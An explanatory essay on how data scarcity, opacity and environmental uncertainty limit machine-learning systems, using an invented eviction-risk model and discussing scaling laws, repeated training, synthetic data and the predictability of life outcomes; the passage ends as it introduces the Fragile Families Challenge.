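# Data scarcity, opacity and environmental uncertainty as constraints on current AI systems

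## How a neural network is trained, tested and put to use

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers that an automatic procedure has fitted to examples. Programmers choose the network's layout and the fitting procedure, but they do not write the rules that turn a given input into an output. Neural networks recognise speech and images, estimate risks for banks and public offices, and, as language models, write text and computer code.

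Three complaints about neural networks recur. The first is data scarcity, which means there are too few examples, or too few of the kind that matters, to train a system for its task or test it. The second is opacity, which means people cannot tell how a system reaches its outputs. Such a system is called a black box. The third is environmental uncertainty, which means not knowing what a system will encounter in use, because outcomes depend partly on chance, conditions change, or people react.

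The rent model is an invented example in which a city office trains a network on records of 2,000 past tenancies, 60 of which ended in eviction. The network estimates each household's risk of eviction, and the office uses the estimates to decide which households to offer help. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) describes similar work with Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Unlike the rent model, which tries to predict eviction itself, the county's models predict which tenants already facing eviction will need homelessness services in the next 12 months. They use county, state and court records from January 2012 to August 2023. The paper's abstract, reprinted in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), reports an advantage of 20 percent or more over simpler ways of choosing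 whom to help.

### Parameters, activations and loss

Suppose the office has 20 input variables for each tenancy: income, rent, months in arrears and so on. The network turns those 20 numbers into a single one, the estimated probability of eviction, and it does this in layers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input variable by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative:

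a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b)

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Units in the next layer do the same arithmetic on this layer's activations, and the output unit maps its sum to a number between 0 and 1. The layers between input and output are called "hidden" layers, and "deep learning" means using networks with several of them.

The weights and constants are the network's parameters. Unlike activations, they are the same for every household, and they do not change once training ends. The rent model, with 16 units in one hidden layer, 8 in a second and a single output unit, has only 481 parameters. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) reports in *Deep Learning* that the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest had 60 million parameters and 650,000 units, and learned from roughly a million pictures.

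Before training the parameters are random and the estimates worthless. Training needs a measure of how bad they are, and that measure is the loss. For a household with outcome y (1 for an eviction, 0 for none) and estimate p, a common choice is

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

When the model gives a household a 3 percent risk of eviction, the loss is 3.51 if the household was evicted and 0.03 if it was not. A model that ignored every input variable and gave all 2,000 households a 3 percent risk, which is the share of evictions in the records, would have an average loss of about 0.135. The network is useful only if its average loss is lower than that.

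An algorithm called back-propagation works out, for each parameter, how the average loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. Nobody chooses the value of any single parameter, and the final 481 values need not follow a rule that a person would recognise. The loss measures error only on the records the office has.

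When the network is in use, a clerk enters a new household's 20 values and the network returns an estimate, such as 0.11. The office still has to decide what to do with it. If the office has money for 100 households, it might help the 100 with the highest estimates, and then only the ranking matters. If it offers help to every household above 10 percent, the estimates themselves need to be accurate.

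### Language models

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network computes activations for each token, layer by layer, and outputs the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. The loss for that step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next.

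The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Marcus discussed the same idea for video, where a network learns by predicting the next frame. He thought it useful, but expected the resulting systems to still need a lot of data.

To generate text, a program uses the network's probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Everything the model works from, including its own output so far, must fit in its context window. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a window of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2026.

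Predicting the next token is only the initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to post-training, in which developers refine a model for particular tasks after its initial training, or let it use more computing power while it produces an answer. The city office could use an existing language model without training one, by pasting in each household's file and asking for a risk estimate. It would still need its 60 evictions to check whether the estimates were accurate.

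### The held-out test

A network can have a low loss on its training records and still do badly on new ones. With 481 parameters, it may come close to memorising 60 evictions, including their quirks, rather than learning patterns that apply to other households. Developers therefore set some records aside before training and measure the finished model only on those, which is called the held-out test. If the office sets aside 400 of its 2,000 tenancies at random, it can expect about 12 evictions among them.

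The choice of score matters as much as the split. A model that predicted "no eviction" for every household would be right about 388 of the 400, or 97 percent, but would find none of the 12 that the office cares about. A better score is the number of those 12 that appear among the households with the highest estimated risk. The test households must also play no part in choosing the model. If the office builds ten versions and keeps whichever scores best on the 400, that score will overstate how well the model performs on new households.

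Twelve evictions are not many to judge by, but the office can use cross-validation to test on all 60. It splits the records into five groups of 400 and trains the model five times, each time testing it on the group left out of training. Learning curves, which plot the score against the number of training examples, help to show whether more records would improve the model.

Cross-validation is usual in soil carbon prediction, where each measurement requires taking a core from the ground. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed this literature in *Advancing Soil Organic Carbon Prediction* and found test scores difficult to compare. Studies of small, uniform areas tend to report better results than studies of large, varied ones, whatever the merits of the model, so a test score depends on the pool of cases as well as the model.

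### What the test takes for granted

The 400 held-out tenancies come from the same files as the other 1,600. Testing on them shows how well the network will perform on next year's households only if those households resemble the ones in the files. Statisticians make the stricter assumption that the cases used in training, in testing and in practice are drawn independently from the same probability distribution.

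David Hume questioned the general form of this assumption in the eighteenth century, when he asked what entitles anyone to expect unobserved cases to be like observed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out the dilemma. Logic cannot prove the principle, because it is not a necessary truth. Its past success cannot support it either, because that argument already assumes that the future will be like the past. The office's problem is smaller than Hume's, because it can compare this year's rents, incomes and housing law with those in its records, and it will sometimes find that they differ. Such a difference between the cases in training and the cases in use is called distribution shift.

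Marcus describes his 1997 experiment showing that the assumption can fail completely even when test results look good. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as training examples. The networks copied those numbers and some even numbers outside the training set, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network returned 14. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so no training example required the last output unit to switch on. A test on a few held-back even numbers could have missed this failure.

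Those networks were tiny by today's standards, and the experiment does not show what a modern language model can do with odd numbers. The test could not reveal the gap in the training cases because the test cases had the same gap, a problem that can arise with a network of any size.

### Complaints with a history

Marcus used the experiment to support a list of ten limits of deep learning as of January 2018. Three of his headings match the three complaints almost word for word. He wrote that deep learning was "data hungry" and "not sufficiently transparent", and that it "presumes a largely stable world". The other seven concerned poor transfer to new tasks, hierarchical structure, open-ended inference, the use of prior knowledge, telling causes from correlations, answers that cannot be fully trusted, and the difficulty of sound engineering.

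He compared how much data people and neural networks need. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can say at once whether they have one, while a network of that period worked best with thousands or millions of examples. On transparency, he pointed out that developers could identify a parameter only by its position in the network, while ordinary programmers can use variables with readable names. To illustrate the problem with assuming a stable world, he cited Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated flu cases from web searches. It did well at first, but then missed the peak of the 2013 season.

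In response to Marcus's list, MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) was inclined to agree that deep learning could not solve everything. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likened the list to the survey in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked an earlier generation of AI. Marcus traced part of the problem back to 1988, when Steven Pinker and Alan Prince discussed a network that produced "membled" as the past tense of "mail".

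Writing seven years after Marcus, Ding and colleagues named three key challenges for AI in predicting soil carbon. Good measurements are sparse and unevenly spread. The models do not show clearly how the input variables lead to the result. Models trained on historical data also struggle to forecast what will happen as land use and climate change. This list is nearly the same as Marcus's, though Ding and colleagues have no stake in the argument about deep learning. It also covers more than neural networks, since the most common method in their survey was the random forest, which combines many decision trees. At least some of these problems therefore come from learning from examples, and would remain if neural networks were replaced with other methods that learn this way.

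### Two meanings of "constraint"

Calling data scarcity, opacity or environmental uncertainty a constraint on AI can mean that it limits what a system can do, or that it limits when people are justified in relying on the system. Marcus was mostly concerned with what systems can do. He thought deep learning might be approaching a limit, and wrote that none of its systems could draw open-ended inferences from real-world knowledge with anything like human accuracy.

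The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records gold-medal performance by leading systems on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A much stronger result followed on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof a day later.

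This may overstate what Claude can do alone. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. A defender of Marcus could add that he had asked for other techniques to supplement deep learning, and that a network working with a logical proof checker is roughly that. Even so, nobody can now assume that opacity or the need for large amounts of data prevents neural networks from doing difficult reasoning.

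The case is just as useful for understanding reliance, because both Claude and, for now, the proof are opaque. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Mathematicians still have grounds to accept it, because a small program outside the network, Lean's kernel, checks each logical step by fixed rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Someone also has to check that the code proves the intended statement. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posed eight days before the release, the first of which was whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians mean.

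Most uses of AI have no such check, and in those uses a model can become more capable without becoming equally reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) examined agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. Even among the latest models of the time, reliability had improved only moderately on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and barely at all on GAIA, a set of questions that require web search and other tools. The gap between ability and reliability depends partly on how success is counted. If an agent succeeds in 80 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 33 percent chance of succeeding in all five. One success may be enough for a researcher looking for a good proof, but a tenant whose file goes through the system once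 cannot choose the best of five results. The study dates from February and its models are no longer the newest, so the size of the gap may have changed.

Nothing like Lean can check the rent model's estimates either. The office learns whether a household lost its home only months after acting on the estimate, and if it helped the household, it cannot observe what would have happened without that help. The office trusts the network based on a held-out test that included a dozen evictions and a belief that next year's tenants will be like those in the files.

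## What counts as too little data, and how far it can be stretched

The city office has 2,000 tenancies on file but only 60 evictions, so whether it has enough data depends on which of the two it counts. Data scarcity can mean any of four shortages, and fixing one often does not help with the others.

### Volume, coverage, labels and permission

The simplest shortage is one of volume, where there are too few examples of any kind, as with written Basque. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) estimate that filtering a large web collection leaves roughly 100 million tokens of text for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. They calculate that a language model with 530 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens, 110,000 times as much.

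Adding more examples does not always fix poor coverage. If none of the office's records come from mobile-home parks, ten times as many records from the same apartment blocks will not help it with a mobile-home tenant. Marcus's networks had this problem, since no amount of training on even numbers would have taught them to copy an odd one.

Labels, the recorded outcomes that a network learns to predict, can be rare or wrong even when other data are plentiful. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, describe PAWS, a system that predicts where poachers will set snares. It divides a park into squares one kilometre wide and learns from patrol records. In Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, very few squares had a recorded snare. Rangers also miss snares, so a square marked "nothing found" may still contain one. A later version trained a separate classifier for each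 level of patrol effort and combined them, which improved its predictions. Despite the poor labels, the predictions were useful in an eight-month field test across 27 areas, where rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in areas of high predicted risk as in areas of low predicted risk.

The rent model may have the same fault. A tenant who moves out under pressure before the landlord goes to court leaves no eviction on file, so the network learns to treat that household as safe.

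Developers may also lack permission to use data that exist. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, thought private messages were unlikely to be used for training on a large scale, partly for legal reasons and partly because they are split among rival companies. The Korean newspaper 아시아경제's *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까* reports that much of the good text still unused is under copyright or behind a paywall, and points to lawsuits against the AI company OpenAI by the New York Times and several authors. The city office might find that hospital bills predict eviction better than anything in its own files, but that privacy law bars it from using them.

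Rare diseases can combine all four problems. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 has about ten patients in a region of a million people. Some of them will have no correct diagnosis on file, and ten people cannot represent every form the disease takes. Their records may also be spread across several hospitals that are not free to pool them. Better record-keeping would help with the diagnoses but would not increase the number of patients.

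### What more data buys

For language models, researchers have measured how the loss falls as data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the results with a formula that the field calls a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on held-out text, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The researchers estimate the other five symbols, which are constants, from the runs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain the terms in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. E is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because the next word is rarely certain even with perfect knowledge of the language. A/N^α is the loss added by having too small a model, and B/D^β is the loss added by having too little data.

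Halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues reported β as 0.28, which gives a factor of about 12, but that value was wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points on a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got β = 0.3658, which gives a factor of about 6.7. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed, and rounding 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error. One clue was a confidence interval so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

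Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team built to test their findings, shows how much is at stake. It has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its predicted loss is

1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974

where the last term is the cost of limited data. Halving that term would take 9.3 trillion tokens and lower the total by about 2 percent. Loss is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, so a 2 percent fall may matter more than it sounds. It is still a poor return on nearly eight trillion extra tokens.

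The formula is better for dividing a compute budget between parameters and tokens than for predicting loss. It implies that parameters and tokens should increase at the same rate, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that this holds under various changes to the analysis. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's loss predictions get worse as the gap in computing power widens between the small runs used to fit it and the large run being predicted.

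In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found one reason. For each of four published sets of runs, they looked for other constants that fitted the data at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. They then extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest run, where estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure missed the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. The figures of 12 and 6.7 are therefore reasonable near the sizes researchers have tried, but they are guesses at much larger sizes.

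A learning curve for the rent model has the same general shape, with a floor that depends partly on chance in people's lives. The office could train on 400, 800 and 1,600 tenancies and plot the three losses. But with the network's size fixed, the formula has three unknown constants, and a curve with three constants can usually fit three points exactly even if it is the wrong curve. The office could therefore tell whether the loss is still falling, but not the level at which it will stop.

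### Too few cases to test on

Scarce data also make it difficult to tell how good a finished model is. Suppose the office flags the riskiest of its 400 held-out households and catches 9 of the 12 that ended in eviction. The score is 75 percent, but a different dozen evictions could easily have given another score. Statisticians express this with a 95 percent confidence interval, and for small samples a common choice is Wilson's formula:

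[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.75, n = 12 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 47 to 91 percent, so the network might miss anywhere from fewer than one in ten evictions to about half.

Choosing between methods is no easier with so few cases. Suppose the office's old rule, which flags anyone three months in arrears, catches 7 of the same 12, and the network catches those 7 and two more. If the two methods were equally good, both disagreements would still favor the same method half the time.

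Cross-validation, which tests on all 60 evictions in turn, narrows the range. If the network detects 45 of them, the interval is roughly 63 to 84 percent. To get within five points either way, the office would need about 290 evictions in the test. Because evictions occur in 3 percent of tenancies, that would take about 9,600 records for testing alone.

Most research on stretching data concerns training. A developer can train on the record of one eviction 20 times, but it still counts as only one case when testing the model.

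### How much public text is left

Even the developers of the largest language models face a shortage of text. In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected, with 80 percent confidence, that training sets would grow as large as that stock between 2026 and 2032.

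The date when the stock of data runs out depends heavily on how developers train. Many train a smaller model on more tokens than is optimal under the scaling law, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. If they use five times the optimal amount of data, the stock is forecast to run out by 2027. At 100 times, it would have run out by 2025.

It is now late 2026, within the predicted window, but the text has not necessarily run out. Infobae's *Elon Musk advierte sobre el límite de datos disponibles* (2026) reports that Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said training had already consumed practically all accumulated human knowledge, but he offered no measurement. The same group at Epoch was too pessimistic in 2022, when it predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It revised the date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better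 for training than books and papers, and that models can train on the same text several times.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year while the computing power spent on initial training quadruples. At those rates, developers will eventually have more computing power than new text to use it on, though it is harder to establish when. Since 2024, there has been much more progress on methods for dealing with that shortage than on estimating its date.

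### Training on the same data again

One pass through the training data is an epoch. A small network such as the rent model normally trains for many epochs, whereas most early large language models trained for one. Muennighoff and colleagues ran more than 400 experiments to find out what the extra passes are worth. They proposed a formula for effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would do as much good:

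D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and R\* a constant that they estimated at about 15. For a language with 100 million tokens, such as Basque, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 100 million |
| 4 | 400 million | 372 million |
| 16 | 1.6 billion | 1.05 billion |
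| 40 | 4 billion | 1.49 billion |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.6 billion |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. The team's measurements support that part of the table. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. Epoch's figure of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so multiplying it by four would count repetition twice.

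The lower rows are less reliable because, in the formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. In practice, after enough repetition a network starts to memorise its training text and gets worse on new text, which is called overfitting. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared repeated training with a single pass over the same text and found that repetition made the model worse in about a quarter of the cases.

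Lovelace and colleagues therefore count repeated tokens in full and add a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

where P is a constant to estimate. The penalty rises with the number of extra passes, R, and with the number of parameters per unique token, N/U. Their most detailed version has four constants in the penalty, and in that version each additional pass does more damage than the one before.

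They tested it by using each formula to choose models for a fixed amount of text and computing power, then training those models. The scores below are perplexities, which are e raised to the power of the average loss. A score of 23 is equivalent to guessing among 23 equally likely tokens.

| Unique tokens | Computing power (operations) | Original scaling law | Effective-data formula | Overfitting penalty |
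|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 25.31 (12 passes) | 23.91 (7 passes) | 22.90 (5 passes) |
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 18.95 (8 passes) | 18.65 (6 passes) | 18.48 (5 passes) |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 20.44 (10 passes) | 19.34 (7 passes) | 17.73 (3 passes) |

The original law is a weak baseline, because Hoffmann's team never meant it for repeated text. The gain over the effective-data formula is smaller, and in the middle row it is slight. The bottom row shows that for a developer who followed the original law, doubling the computing power on the same text made the model worse, from 18.95 to 20.44. The overfitting penalty led to a larger model and fewer passes, and the extra computing power then improved the result.

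Chai and Xiong explain much of the disagreement over whether the right number of passes is four, sixteen or three. They found that a second pass is worth 87 to 102 percent as much as fresh text at every budget they tried. Beyond that, the best number of passes depends on whether the amount of unique text grows with the model. With unique text fixed at a billion tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in step with the model, the best number hardly changed. They also found that running through one portion of the text several times before moving to the next gave a clearly higher loss than spreading out the same number of repeats.

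Chai and Xiong predict that the best model for 500 million unique tokens has only 164 million parameters and trains for about five passes over the text, and that computing power beyond that raises the loss. But Lovelace and colleagues still saw improvement at 2.2 billion parameters with the same amount of text. The two groups used different text and training settings, and Chai and Xiong based their prediction on models of up to 361 million parameters. The best model size for a given body of text probably depends on the training method, and work on overfitting also suggests this.

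### Weight decay and ensembles

Weight decay is an old defence against overfitting. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. A weight stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, so the model keeps patterns that recur and tends to lose the quirks of a single example.

Kim and colleagues studied how well a model could perform when trained on 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. With the usual settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. They then searched for better settings and found that the largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. With that change, performance improved consistently with model size, and the trend pointed to a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

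The team achieved an even lower loss with an ensemble, training several models separately from different random starts and averaging their outputs. Three models of 300 million parameters each were enough to bring the loss below 3.43. Averaging probably helped because separately trained models pick up somewhat different patterns from the same text.

The often-quoted figure that these methods need 5.17 times less data comes from the best combination. It compares limits extrapolated to infinitely many infinitely large models trained on 200 million tokens, so no trained model has achieved it, and it deserves some caution given the trouble with extrapolated scaling laws. The paper also reports measured results. A single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement. When the team continued training an existing model on mathematical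 text, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than ordinary training on 73 billion.

Strong weight decay also changes the comparison between ordinary language models, which predict the next token, and diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models need two to five times as much data as ordinary models when training makes a single pass. But diffusion models can repeat the same data far more often, and their formula predicts about 1,100 useful passes for a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

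*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran a fairer comparison on 100 million tokens and found that the diffusion model's advantage disappeared when both models used strong weight decay. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary one. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the ordinary model may not have been better either. Hiding some of the input did help ordinary models a little even with strong weight decay, by about as much as having 1.3 times the text.

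Training 20 networks of 481 parameters takes very little time, so the city office can easily use both methods. Choosing the settings is harder. To compare ten strengths of weight decay, the office would have to score them all on the same 60 evictions, and the differences between the scores may be mostly noise.

### Borrowing from other data

Transfer means training on one body of data and using the result on another. The office could start with a network trained on evictions in ten other cities and continue its training on the local 2,000 tenancies. The network would not have to relearn the patterns this city shares with the others, such as the link between arrears and eviction, from just 60 cases.

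Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, measured how much mixing in plentiful text helps when a language has little of its own. They limited German to amounts as small as 50 million tokens, mixed it with practically unlimited English, and trained more than 2,000 models on this and similar mixtures. A model with 539 million parameters did best when German made up only 1.9 percent of the mix, which works out to about 20 passes over the German text at the length of training they used. Across their experiments, 15 to 20 passes were often best, compared with about four in the studies that repeated all of their data. The steady supply of new English seems to keep the model from memorising the German.

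German is not really a scarce language, and the team knew exactly how good its small German sample was. Similar results with French and Swahili make the finding more convincing, but real Basque text may cover a narrower range of subjects and styles than a random sample of 100 million tokens from a rich collection. English can make up for only some of that missing coverage.

In another experiment relevant to coverage, they compared training on the top 1 percent of web documents by quality with training on a larger set of slightly lower quality, between the 90th and 99th percentiles. After 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.80 with the narrow set and 2.33 with the broader one, so using somewhat worse text was better than repeating the best text too often.

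A form of pretraining also exists for small tables like the office's. TabPFN is a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables generated from random rules of cause and effect. A user gives it a whole table, with outcomes filled in for past cases and missing for new ones, and it predicts the missing outcomes without changing its parameters. Its training contained nothing about rent or courts, but it learned how columns in a table tend to relate to an outcome, which an ordinary network has to learn from a random start. This can be a real advantage with only 60 evictions. However, TabPFN provides no information about mobile-home parks if the office's table has none.

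### Data that a model generates

A developer who runs short of real data can use a model to generate synthetic data. Infobae lists Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that do this, and its examples are models from 2024 and early 2025, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Phi-4.

The best-known objection is model collapse: when each model trains on the output of the one before, rare cases disappear and the results drift towards the average. Shumailov and colleagues published the result in *Nature* in 2024, and The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) summarises it. According to 아시아경제, a few generations were enough to produce gibberish.

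The rent model shows why rare cases disappear first. Suppose 2 of the 2,000 tenancies ended in eviction after a long hospital stay. A generator that reproduces every proportion perfectly will produce 2,000 artificial tenancies with two such cases on average, but by chance it will produce none about 14 percent of the time. If the next generator trains only on those records, it has no example to copy, and that kind of eviction is gone for good. After five generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 54 percent, even if no generator makes a mistake.

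Critics of the result reply that developers do not throw their real data away. If the original 2,000 tenancies stay in the training set for every generation, the two hospital cases stay in it too. Extreme collapse results from replacing real data with synthetic data, and adding synthetic data to the real data is much safer.

The reply assumes that developers can tell which data are real. This is easy with a city's own files and harder on the web. In August 2026, the Pew Research Center found traces of machine writing in over a third of the pages put online after ChatGPT came out, according to The AI Downside. Such traces don't prove that a machine wrote a page, and developers still have the text they collected before ChatGPT, but they cannot simply assume that people wrote the text from recent years.

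Avoiding collapse is also a modest goal. If a generator learns from 60 evictions, the synthetic tenancies it produces contain no information about eviction beyond those 60 cases and the generator's assumptions. Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*, expects diminishing returns from synthetic material. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. In those fields a program can often check an answer, as Lean checks a proof, so a developer can discard the incorrect outputs. The check adds information that the generator did not have. No program can check whether a synthetic tenant would have been evicted.

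### Whether a handful of examples is now enough

There is a good case that much of this is out of date, because scarcity was a problem for networks trained from scratch. A current language model can use Marcus's word "schmister" correctly as soon as someone defines it in the prompt. The office could likewise put three old case files in the prompt as examples instead of training a model.

The objection is largely right about labels. Someone who wants to sort letters from tenants into complaints and requests no longer needs thousands of labelled letters, because the model has already learned what complaints look like from an enormous amount of text. The few examples in the prompt mainly show the model which of its existing abilities to use.

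A model's ability to learn from a few examples comes from its pretraining data, so a model that saw little Basque in pretraining has less to draw on when it is given a few Basque examples. Larger models do not remove the problem. Sedova and colleagues found that larger models get more out of a small sample than smaller ones do, although they overfit sooner. Xu and colleagues compared models trained on 100 million tokens with models trained on 400 million, and found that the gap in loss widened as the models grew. A large model trained on scarce data may therefore outperform a small one but fall further short of what it could have done with more data.

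For the rent model, a language model may well contain the general connection between arrears and eviction. It is unlikely to contain the habits of the city's landlords, or how quickly the local court hears cases, unless somebody has written about them. Three case files cannot provide much of this local information either.

Pretraining does help the office by leaving more evictions for testing. If the office needs only three as examples, it can test the model on the other 57, instead of the 12 it set aside before. If the model catches 43 of the 57, again about 75 percent, the interval would be 63 to 85 percent rather than 47 to 91. Narrowing it further would require more evictions on file, but the office is trying to prevent evictions.

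## How predictable people's lives and social events are

More eviction records would make the office's test more precise, but they might improve the predictions only slightly, because one household can lose its home while another with the same income, rent and arrears keeps its own.

### Chance, ignorance and surprise

Part of the uncertainty in any risk estimate comes from chance. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a tenant's car might break down the week before the rent is due, and nothing the office could have recorded a year earlier would have helped it predict the breakdown.

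Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, shrinks with more information. If only two evictions on file followed a long hospital stay, the true risk of eviction after such a stay could be 5 percent or 30 percent. A few hundred similar cases would narrow that range, but they would not show which households will lose their homes.

Predictions can also fail because of events that nobody considered. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that some situations are too unlike earlier ones for anyone to put a probability on the outcome, and he used the word "uncertainty" only for these. In 2020, many American governments suspended evictions during the pandemic. A network trained on eviction records up to 2019 would have had no input variable for such a ban, and its estimates would have appeared as confident as before.

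Fagan (2022) argues in *The Un-Modeled World* that no model of human affairs can be perfect, because people keep inventing things. In Fagan's example, if Ke Jie, a champion at the board game go, could change the rules so that players captured pieces only at the edges of the board, he would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it had retrained. The argument is probably right, but it leaves open how large the errors will be.

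### An exact split of the error

For squared error, there is a formula that separates what more examples can fix from what they cannot. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, write it as

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

Y is the outcome (1 for an eviction, 0 for none), X is the household's input variables and f(X) is the network's estimate. The left side is the expected squared error. The variance term on the right is the irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among households with identical input variables. The last term is the learning error, the squared gap between the network's estimate and the true average outcome for such households.

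Suppose 100 households have identical input variables and 10 of them lose their homes. The best estimate of each household's risk is 10 percent, and even that leaves an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the network estimates 30 percent, the learning error adds 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.13. More tenancy records could remove the learning error, but not the remaining 0.09.

The 0.09 is "irreducible" only for a model with these 20 input variables. Suppose the office learns that 20 of the 100 landlords plan to sell, and that 8 of the 10 evictions are among their tenants. Adding landlords' plans to sell as a variable lowers the irreducible error to 0.0675. Irreducible error therefore includes both pure chance and the effects of everything the office did not measure. But adding a variable may also raise the learning error, because the network now has to estimate two averages, each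 from a smaller group.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known attempt to measure how predictable life outcomes, including eviction, are is an open contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The contest used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Entrants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. The variables came from interviews with parents, teachers and the children, as well as home visits and vocabulary tests.

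For half the families, entrants also received six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's grades and "grit", material hardship, eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether they had taken job training. Entrants had to predict the same outcomes for the other families. The organisers kept some of the answers secret until the contest ended in August 2017.

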